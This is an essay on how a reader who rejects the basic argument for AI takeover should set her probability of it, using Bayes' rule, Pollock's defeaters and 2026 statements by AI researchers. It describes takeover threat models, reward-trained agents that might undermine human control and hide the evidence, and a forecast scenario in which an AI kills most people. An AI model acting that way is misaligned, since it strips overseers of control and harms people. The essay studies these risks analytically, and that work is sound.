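# Unconvincing arguments and the probability of AI takeover

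## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Some artificial intelligence researchers believe that machines more capable than people could take lasting control of the world from humanity, and that everyone might die as a result. Many thoughtful people read the short, standard argument for this belief and are not persuaded, because they find a step that does not follow or a word that changes meaning partway through. Yet they have found nothing to show that such a takeover won't happen, and they know that some of the people who build AI systems fear it. What probability should readers assign to AI takeover if they have rejected the argument for it and have nothing to replace it with?

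For example, Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, listed more than a dozen gaps in the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin.) She still concluded that the risk was "a reasonable concern", though she could not see how anyone would come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusions are consistent with a very wide range of probabilities.

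### The basic case

Grace's outline of the argument, which she calls the basic case, has three premises. She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. If developers build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it works to bring about particular outcomes.
2. The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
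3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they will be able to take control of it from people.

Goal-directed AI seems plausible mostly because it would be economically useful, since a company can give such a system an objective and leave the planning to it. Grace adds that training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, and that a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent and so become more goal-directed. Readers often stop accepting the argument at the idea of goal-directedness, because a system could pursue a shop's profits the way a decent employee does, without wanting to reshape the universe to increase them.

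Two claims support the premise about bad goals. The first is that nobody knows how to write down what people want, or how to give a powerful system a chosen goal and be sure the system has adopted it. The second is that most goals give whoever holds them a reason to gather resources that others need. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete for energy if it were scarce. Disagreement about the premise is usually over how large the error in an AI system's values would be, because a system whose values are slightly wrong might be no worse than a human whose values differ from one's own.

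Supporters of the argument expect intelligence to give AI systems the power to impose those goals. The systems might gain that power suddenly, through a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, or slowly, by gaining money and influence faster than people can. Many doubters reply that humans owe their power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and that an intelligent AI system would not automatically be able to draw on either.

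The outline repeatedly uses words like "likely" and "probably", so even a reader who accepts all of it need not be certain of its conclusion. It is also conditional on someone building superhuman AI. Whether and when that will happen is a separate question, so a person could grant all three premises and still expect no takeover this century.

### A bad argument, an unlikely conclusion and a safe one to ignore

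People who reject the basic case tend to conflate three claims: that the argument fails, that its conclusion is improbable, and that one may ignore its conclusion. Each claim needs different support.

If the basic case fails, it doesn't follow that AI takeover is improbable. That is a further claim about the world, and it needs its own reason. Suppose a student hands in a proof that some large number is prime, and the teacher finds a mistake in the third line. The number may still be prime. To judge how likely that is, the teacher needs other evidence, such as how common primes are among numbers of that size.

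Whether it is reasonable to ignore a conclusion depends on what is at stake and what can be done. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they think a fire this year is very unlikely. A person might also sensibly ignore a disaster they think is quite likely, because nothing could be done about it.

In conversation, people can move from "I wasn't convinced" to "it won't happen", and then to "I needn't think about it", without noticing the change. Those who are worried make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who finds even a 2% chance of extinction intolerable may end up defending every premise of the basic case, as though giving up one would remove the reason to worry.

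### September 2026

For years this was mostly a specialists' dispute. It became a public one over two days in September 2026.

On Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI, and he said the companies were not acting responsibly, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his X post, in which he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit they are afraid.

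Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He was talking about future systems and, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, called the risk from existing models "low". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

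The next day Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, explained why he was joining the board of its nonprofit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He gave two reasons. First, once AI systems can do all of the research that improves AI, progress might speed up so much that superintelligence follows within about six months. Second, developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented the statement as support for what the Anthropic researchers had said.

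Critics explained this by saying that the companies were talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them as incumbents. Axios reported the charge but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. The charge is also less plausible for Coxon, who had just left, than for those who stayed.

### An event, a time span and a condition

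P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person gives to catastrophe from AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects some of these estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%, Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, would say only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The estimates can't be compared unless each person specifies which outcome they mean.

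In this report, an AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Extinction means no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. A catastrophe is either extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control.

These events overlap but are not the same. AI systems might take over and leave people alive. Terrorists might use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without takeover. People might also willingly hand over their power a little at a time and find that they could not get it back, which would leave them disempowered even though no AI system had acted against their wishes. These definitions count every takeover and every extinction caused by AI as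 a catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think either is more probable than catastrophe. The definitions don't determine whether takeover or extinction is more probable, because each can happen without the other.

Christiano has given several figures in a short time, and they show how much the wording matters. He gave two in a footnote in September and others in a lecture in Toronto in November. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the lecture at length. About a week later he gave more in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports those figures. Hubinger's figure is in the last row for comparison.

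| Figure | Event | Time span | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year from September 2026 | None | Christiano |
| 15% | The same | Three years from September 2026 | None | Christiano |
| About 50% | AI takeover | Not specified | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Wilkins |
| About 20% | Normal life ends for a given person through death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | One year from November 2026 | None | Wilkins |
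| Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | None | Constantin |
| "Significantly more than" 10% | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | Developers race ahead without precautions | Constantin |
| Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | None | Axios |

A newspaper could accurately report Christiano's estimate as 4%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The only difference in his rows that is clearly a change of mind is in his figure for the coming year, which rose from 4% in September to about 10% in November. He cited, among other things, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The 20% is consistent with the 10% because it also includes deaths from takeover attempts that fail.

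Estimates of risk also depend on the time span they cover. If the risk were a steady 4% a year, the chance of disaster within three years would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Christiano said 15%, so in September he must have thought the two later years more dangerous on average than the first, at roughly 6% a year if the first passed without disaster.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Christiano's 15% are estimates of different events, so they may not reflect agreement. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, and Christiano the chance of losing control within three, after which, he wrote, most people "could die". Someone could accept both figures or only one of them.

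Conditions cause the most confusion, and the basic case is itself conditional. If only superhuman AI could carry out a takeover, then over any given period

P(takeover) = P(superhuman AI) × P(takeover, if there is superhuman AI).

Someone might think there is a 50% chance of superhuman AI within twenty years, and a 10% chance of takeover in that time if it comes. Asked for a p(doom), this person might say 10% or 5%, depending on whether they took the question to assume that superhuman AI arrives. A doubt about the basic case affects only the probability of takeover if superhuman AI arrives.

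One also cannot always work backwards from published figures to the probability of takeover given superintelligence. In the interview, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away…*, Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows down. His 10% chance of takeover is not conditional on there being no slowdown, so dividing it by one third does not show that he expects takeover in 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives.

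### Credence and Bayes' rule

These figures are credences, not frequencies, because there are no past cases of superhuman AI to count. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim finds it about as believable as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Christiano wrote that his numbers stated his "subjective beliefs" and did not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", in remarks quoted by Scribner.

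Even so, there is a rule for how a credence ought to change. The starting probability, or prior, is the credence a person holds before taking some argument or observation into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation counts: it is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

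new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim and E for the observation, that is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

A passenger is waiting for her suitcase at an airport. Her airline loses one suitcase in twenty on this route, so the odds that it has lost hers start at 1 to 19. Half of the bags from her flight have come out, and hers is not among them. The probability that she would not have seen it yet is 1 if the airline lost it and ½ if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by ½, or 2, and the odds move to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. If her suitcase is still missing when nine tenths of the bags are out, the ratio is 10 and the odds are 10 to 19, a probability of a little over a third.

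If rain outside the terminal is equally probable whether or not the bag is lost, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her probability that the bag is lost.

Suppose a second passenger has waited just as long at the next carousel without seeing her bag, but her airline loses only one bag in two hundred. The same likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds that her bag is lost from 1:199 to 10:199, a probability of under 5%. Both passengers have seen the same thing and reasoned correctly from it, but the first is about seven times as confident that her bag is lost, entirely because she started with a higher probability. Passengers can look up an airline's record. There is no such record for AI takeover, so the starting probability is a matter of judgement, and so is the likelihood ratio for almost anything a person might read or observe on the subject.

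## What a failed argument does to a probability

Most objections to the basic case show that its premises do not support its conclusion, but few are reasons to think that AI takeover won't happen. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of objection undercutting and the second kind rebutting. The two kinds affect a probability differently.

### Undercutting and rebutting

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* is about reasoning that new information can upset even when every premise is true. He called such information a defeater. A traveller who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Then she sees a black one in Australia. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think her conclusion false.

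An undercutting defeater removes the support that reasons give a conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark takes away the reason for believing Herbert, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, because incompetent ornithologists are sometimes right by accident.

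Most of the gaps Grace listed in the basic case are undercutting defeaters, like Simon's. For example, an AI system could pursue a shop's profits like a decent employee, but that doesn't mean the systems companies build will. A reliable way of giving a system a chosen goal would be a rebutting defeater, since it would make takeover less likely however strong the arguments for expecting it are. Some objections could be of either kind. The possibility that AI systems will lack the shared knowledge and cooperation that gave humans their power undercuts the basic case, but good evidence that they will lack them would rebut it.

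Pollock's two kinds of defeater are probably not a complete list. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments*, a 2020 paper in the journal *Filozofia*, argues that they omit some important ways of attacking an argument. But they are enough to explain the mistake in going from "I wasn't convinced" to "it won't happen", which treats an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one. Logicians call this the argument from fallacy. People have argued badly both that AI will take over and that it won't, so this reasoning would make both conclusions false, which is impossible.

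An argument can fail while its conclusion survives, as happened with the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before the collider opened, people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the calculation that did most to reassure them. It relied on cosmic rays having caused similar collisions throughout the universe for ages, and it put the risk below one in 500 million per year of operation. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. Nobody could have observed the Earth being destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion, which made the collider look safer than the original calculation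 had.

Pollock holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, so defeating the basic case matters most to someone who had no other argument for its conclusion. He also considers arguments that defeat each other. If Jones says it is raining and the equally reliable Smith says it isn't, one should form no belief about whether it is raining. That seems right about belief, but a person deciding whether to take an umbrella still needs some idea of how likely rain is.

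### What an unsuccessful search shows

If objections to the basic case only undercut it, the right probability is often somewhat lower than the one held before hearing the case, because failing to find a good argument is itself evidence. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, give the example of someone who looks for her keys on the bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys aren't there. Astronomers reasoned the same way after repeated searches failed to find Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to be disturbing Mercury's orbit.

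The rule behind this follows from the law of total probability. Let H be the claim that AI takeover will happen, and let E be the event that a reader who looks for a persuasive argument for H finds one. Either she finds one or she doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Her starting probability is thus a weighted average of the two probabilities she might end up with, so it lies between them. If finding a good argument would raise her probability, finding none must lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for many years, called this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay of that name on the site Read the Sequences.

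Yudkowsky uses witch trials to illustrate breaking the rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that the courts took both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches try to seem virtuous. He wrote that they also counted both fear and its absence as proof. A person worried about AI takeover breaks the same rule if a good argument for it would alarm her but a bad one wouldn't reassure her at all. So does a doubter who takes comfort from every bad argument but wouldn't be troubled by a good one.

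A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A reader starts with a 10% probability of AI takeover. She thinks she has a 60% chance of finding a persuasive argument for it if takeover is coming, and a 30% chance if it isn't, because people can argue persuasively for false things. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, takeover is coming in 100, and she finds a persuasive argument in 60 of those. She also finds one in 270 of the other 900. Finding one therefore raises her probability to 60 in 330, or about 18%, and finding none lowers it to 40 in 670, or about 6%. The average weighted by the chance of each outcome, 0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0%, is still 10%.

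If she is more confident that a real danger would have come with a good argument, she might put the chance of finding one at 95% instead of 60%. Finding none then lowers her probability of takeover from 10% to about 0.8%. Throughout the table, the starting probability is 10% and the chance of finding a persuasive argument if takeover isn't coming is 30%.

| Chance of finding a persuasive argument if takeover is coming | Probability after finding one | Probability after finding none |
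|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 18% | 6% |
| 95% | 26% | 0.8% |

Two people can agree that the arguments are poor, start from the same probability, and still end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of more than ten. They disagree about how likely it is that someone would have found a good argument by now if the danger were real. Clever people have worked on the question for years, and many of them badly want to convince others, which is some reason to expect a good argument by now. But the systems in question don't exist yet, and a danger can be real when nobody is in a position to argue well for it. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which, as Ord and colleagues point out, nobody knew about at the time. A colleague who looked for the mistake would not have found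 it, and his failure would have been poor evidence that the Earth was young.

The thoroughness of the search also matters. Someone who has read two unconvincing essays about AI has learned less about whether there is a good argument that AI takeover is likely than someone who has read most of the literature.

The starting probability matters as much as it did for the two airline passengers. In the 60% case, finding no good argument multiplies the odds by 4/7, whatever they were before. A starting probability of 10% falls to 6%, while one of 50% falls only to 36%. How to choose the starting probability is a separate and difficult question.

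The rule allows someone to predict which way her mind will probably change. Joe Carlsmith, who has applied the rule to AI risk, says people often mistakenly think it forbids this. The reader in the example knows she has a 67% chance of ending up with a lower probability than she started with, but the likely small fall has to balance the less likely large rise. The rule does limit how confidently she can predict a large rise. Someone whose probability is now 10% can't consistently think it more likely than not that she will later say 20% or higher, because her expected future probability would then be above 10%.

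### A sceptic's sum

Logan Zoellner applies this kind of reasoning in a LessWrong forum post, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. The arguments Zoellner calls bad are long lists of claims with little evidence. The weak ones amount to the claim that AI will be powerful, powerful things are unpredictable, and AI could therefore doom everyone. Zoellner ignores the bad arguments and counts the weak ones as one bit of evidence in total, reasoning that most of them rephrase one another. Zoellner starts from the 13% given by bettors on the prediction market Manifold and says this evidence raises it to 30%.

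The arithmetic is wrong. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, and doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87, or about 23%.

Ignoring an argument means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Zoellner does this because anyone who receives a list of a hundred arguments can write a hundred for the opposite view. If that is right, such lists are about as likely to appear whether or not takeover is coming, so they shouldn't change anyone's probability. But Zoellner also asked readers for an argument that was neither bad nor weak. If receiving a strong one would have raised the probability, then not receiving one should lower it, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that. It may not need to, if the people betting on Manifold already knew that nobody had a strong argument. In that case the 13% already reflects the absence of one, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

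One reply to the post accepted that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, and added that "the arguments for survival are equally incomplete and bad". Conservation of expected evidence applies to the search for either kind of argument. The reader in the earlier example started at 10% and found no persuasive argument for takeover, which multiplied her odds by 4/7. Suppose she also looks for a persuasive argument that takeover won't happen, with a 60% chance of finding one if it won't and a 30% chance if it will. Finding none multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.4, or 7/4, which returns her to 10%. This assumes the two search results are independent given whether takeover will happen. Her estimate would be too low if she counted only the first search and too high if she counted only the second.

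### When the probability should not move

Sometimes a person can discover that an argument is bad and rightly change nothing.

Someone who finds a flaw in the basic case may never have relied on it. If her 10% comes entirely from the fact that people who build AI systems are afraid of them, the flaw gives her no direct reason to lower it, though it might give her an indirect one if those people are afraid because of the basic case. Philosophers disagree about how much undercutting in general has to do with what a belief is based on. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only together with a further belief about what one's original belief was based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects that view. On either view, the failure of an argument can't remove support that the argument never provided.

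She may also have expected the argument to be weak whether or not its conclusion was true. Many people would predict holes in any short popular case for a large claim about the future. If the holes are equally likely either way, finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the top row of the table. Someone who set her starting probability after reading Grace's list of gaps shouldn't lower it again when she notices one of them herself.

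The hardest case is when a listener has heard only one weak advocate and stronger versions of the argument exist. How she should respond depends on what she expected of the advocate. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes an experiment in which people judged a contest about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each could show the judge one. One contestant won if the judge decided that the average length was over five inches, and the other won if the judge decided that it was under. If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, the stick taken at face value is slight evidence for "longer". But a contestant who had a nine-inch stick would surely have shown it, so the six-inch stick is also evidence that there wasn't one.

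Beforehand, the experimenters asked participants which stick they would expect a contestant to show. Of the 723 who completed the task properly, 485 expected the strongest one available. After seeing weak evidence, this group rated the contestant's side 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238, who did not expect the strongest stick first, gave an average rating of 50.1. So weak evidence backfired only among people who thought they were seeing the strongest evidence available. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational observer can react this way, becoming less confident in a claim after seeing weak evidence for it that would have been easy to improve.

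A bad argument for AI takeover should lower a reader's probability of takeover only to the extent that its author knew the best arguments and would have used them. Barnett and colleagues mention related work on faint praise. If a teacher's reference says only that James has very good handwriting, readers will infer that he is a weak student, but the same remark from someone who hardly knows him means little. A specialist's book-length case is like the teacher's reference. No one would expect a post on X, such as the one in which Coxon announced his resignation, to give the strongest version of the argument, so its flaws are weak evidence against takeover.

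Some evidence suggests that people who find arguments weak have not always heard the good ones. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The more strongly participants agreed that the arguments they had previously heard against their belief were weak, the less the conversations moved them, though the statistical support for that pattern was equivocal. Yet even among people whose agreement was well above average, the conversations reduced belief by 9.4 points more than the control condition did. Some of the weakness they had seen was probably in their sources rather than in the case itself. But the study doesn't rule out that their beliefs were closer to the truth, or that they tend to discount counterevidence of any kind.

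### Arguments that might still be sound

Real readers are seldom as certain that the argument fails as we have assumed so far. They have found a step that looks wrong, but they might have misunderstood it.

Ord and colleagues have a formula for this. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

They devised it for the opposite problem, very reassuring reports. Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the risk if the report is right. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

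They note that with very high estimates the same doubt pushes the probability down. Take an argument that would make takeover 50% likely if it were sound. A reader gives it a 20% chance of being sound, and thinks takeover 3% likely if it isn't. Her probability should be

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.124, or 12.4%.

After another evening with the argument she thinks it has only a 5% chance of being sound:

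0.5 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0535, or about 5.4%.

She gives the argument only a 20% chance of being sound, but it still contributes most of her 12.4% probability of takeover. If she gave it a 5% chance, it would contribute a little under half of the resulting total. If she became certain that it was unsound, her probability of takeover would fall to 3%, and further criticism of that argument could not lower it.

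The 20% is less harsh than it sounds, because she could reach it while thinking each premise more likely true than not. If an argument needs three premises and she gives each a 58% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three hold is about 20%. In long arguments, even small doubts about each step add up. The collider calculation took around thirty steps, and Ord and colleagues work out that even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far more than the risk the calculation was meant to rule out. But only the steps that the conclusion depends on should be counted. One of the replies to Zoellner used this point to dispute the idea that long arguments are automatically weak, since much of their length is explanation, or detail that could be wrong without affecting the conclusion.

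Having several separate arguments raises the chance that at least one is sound. If ten independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being sound, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built their safety case for the Large Hadron Collider on this principle. They argued that any black holes it made would rapidly decay. In case that was wrong, they argued that black holes which didn't decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and so cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. In case that was wrong as well, they argued from the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars. The basic case, by contrast, needs all three of its premises, so it fails if any one is false. Christiano's worry about training agents to maximize reward is partly a separate argument, since it starts from what developers do now, but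 like the basic case it needs AI systems that can outmanoeuvre people.

The number that matters most to an unpersuaded person is P(X | not A), her 3%. This may differ from the probability she had before she heard the argument. If she was at 3% beforehand, refuting the argument has merely undone its effect, as Pollock's undercutting would suggest. If she was at 5%, the refutation has lowered her probability below where it started, presumably because she expected a real danger to come with a better argument. P(X | not A) is also the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Published science offers at least some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. But they wrote that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the chance of disaster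 if the collider's safety report was flawed.

They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was mistaken, the remaining 10% would still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million. A refutation of the basic case is also an argument, and its author can be wrong. How much a person should doubt her own verdict depends on her judgement, which the formula takes as given.

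### Learning something without learning a fact

It is odd to treat the discovery of a bad argument as evidence. When the passenger at the carousel sees that her suitcase hasn't come out, she learns a fact about the world. But a reader who notices that "goal" changed its meaning between two premises learns nothing about AI systems, because she has only worked out what follows from words that were already in front of her.

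Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for this kind of learning. It requires credences to be coherent, meaning that they must not commit a person to a set of bets that would lose money in every possible state of the world. Logical truths hold in every possible state of the world, so anyone less than certain of one would accept a bet against it and be sure to lose. A coherent person must therefore be certain of every logical truth, a condition called logical omniscience. She would see the gap in a failed argument as soon as she saw the argument, so it would never change her credences more than it should, and she would learn nothing from being told that it fails.

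Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, thought this absurd. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress. He had come to the subject through a puzzle of Clark Glymour's, now called the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had sent astronomers looking for Vulcan. The anomaly had been known for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, both on its own and given Einstein's theory. By Bayes' rule, it therefore could not raise the probability of the theory, yet it plainly raised Einstein's confidence.

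According to Garber, Einstein learned in 1915 that his equations entailed Mercury's orbit, which he already knew. The unpersuaded reader also already knew the facts about AI, but she learns that they don't support what she had thought they supported.

One idea, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is to let a person's credences change as she thinks. When she learns that a hypothesis entails some piece of evidence, she makes the evidence certain given the hypothesis, then adjusts her other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objected that she could do this by raising, lowering or keeping her probability for the hypothesis, so the method doesn't determine what that probability should be. In Einstein's case the method changes nothing, because the evidence was already certain.

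Garber's own proposal was a more modest theory, in which a Bayesian doesn't have to know all of logic. She assigns probabilities only to the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. One of these may be "this hypothesis entails that evidence", which she can treat as a single unit with no inner structure. She may give it any credence between 0 and 1, provided that if she is certain of both the hypothesis and the entailment, she is also certain of the evidence. Garber proved that credences of this kind can be coherent. When the Bayesian learns whether the entailment holds, she updates on it as she would on any other fact. The same approach makes sense of giving an argument a 20% chance of being sound, whereas a logically omniscient reader would have to give it 0 or 1, so far as soundness is a matter of logic.

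Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, takes a different approach that originated with the philosopher Ian Hacking. On this view, the states of the world that matter are those a person has not yet ruled out for herself, which may include some that are logically impossible. It is not irrational for a first-year student filling in a truth table to be unsure of the result before she reaches the last row. Learning, whether by looking or by thinking, removes some of the remaining possibilities.

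Pettigrew's main example uses letters instead of concrete claims, but it is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a reader pictures takeover as a sudden coup and gives "AI takeover" a probability of 4%. Asked separately whether AI systems might slowly acquire lasting control against people's wishes, she says 6%. She then notices that a slow takeover is also a takeover, so she must give takeover at least 6% and at most 10%. If she also holds that no takeover could be both sudden and slow, her probability must be exactly 10%, more than double her original figure, even though she has learned no new facts about AI.

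Howson (2017) argues in *Putting on the Garber style?* that solutions like Garber's to the problem of old evidence fail, and that an ordinary Bayesian solution was available all along. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) goes further and holds that the problem rests on a misunderstanding. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) instead gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical claims and improves them over time, though the paper concedes that the way the algorithm updates is "not very transparent".

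The dispute is about what justifies a person in changing her mind by thinking alone, and nobody disputes that Einstein was right to change his. If Garber is right, a reader who becomes certain that the basic case fails should change her probability of takeover to P(X | not A), the probability of takeover given that the argument is unsound. That probability depends on what she believes about AI apart from the argument, so logic alone won't settle it.

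## The case for returning to a low probability

A reader who decides that the basic case is unsound still needs to know how probable AI takeover is without it. Many sceptics think it is very improbable, because no machine has ever taken control of a country, let alone the world, and people ordinarily think that kinds of events that have never happened are unlikely. Grace thinks it unlikely on its face that a superhuman AI system could rapidly destroy the world, "since no other entity has ever done that". If the basic case and similar arguments were all that raised the probability above this low level, it should fall back when they fail.

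Suppose a woman hears that someone has poisoned the town reservoir, and she stops drinking the water. Then she learns that the story began with a misread laboratory report, and she starts drinking it again. She has no proof that the water is safe, but people almost never poison reservoirs, and that was a good enough reason to trust the water before she heard the story.

A reader might start with a 0.5% probability of takeover, which is odds of 1 to 199. If she gives an argument a likelihood ratio of 50, her odds rise to 50 to 199, or about 20%. If she then finds that the argument is worthless, and she never expected a better one, its ratio should have been 1 and she returns to 0.5%. This is better reasoning than concluding that takeover won't happen because the argument was bad, since her low figure comes from what she believed before she heard it.

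### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of AI catastrophe since at least 2018, when he published *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) on 6 October, and Pinker answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) on 23 November.

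Pinker's long answer opens with one of the endings of AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander and others published in 2025. In that ending, an AI system covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds that people are in its way, and kills almost all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, which Alexander and his coauthors had thought the most likely year, was then about six weeks away.

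The approaching date is weak evidence against the forecast. Even in the story, people survive until 2030, and the most likely single year can still have a low probability. Pinker mentions that the authors' median dates were later. A detailed story is also just one of many ways for something to happen. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% probability might give this particular version 0.1%. If she then decides that this version is impossible, her total should fall only to about 9.9%. Ridiculing one scenario should therefore barely change the total unless the others share its flaw.

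Pinker thinks the arguments for expecting an AI takeover share a mistaken idea of intelligence. In his view, people who worry about takeover treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and then to an omniscient machine. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

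Alexander answers that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. In the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says these systems will pass humans at some point. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just short of human ability.

Alexander also reminds Pinker of his past predictions. In 2022 they argued over why GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table when someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed they would keep making them. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the systems of the day would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the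 equations for fluid flow.

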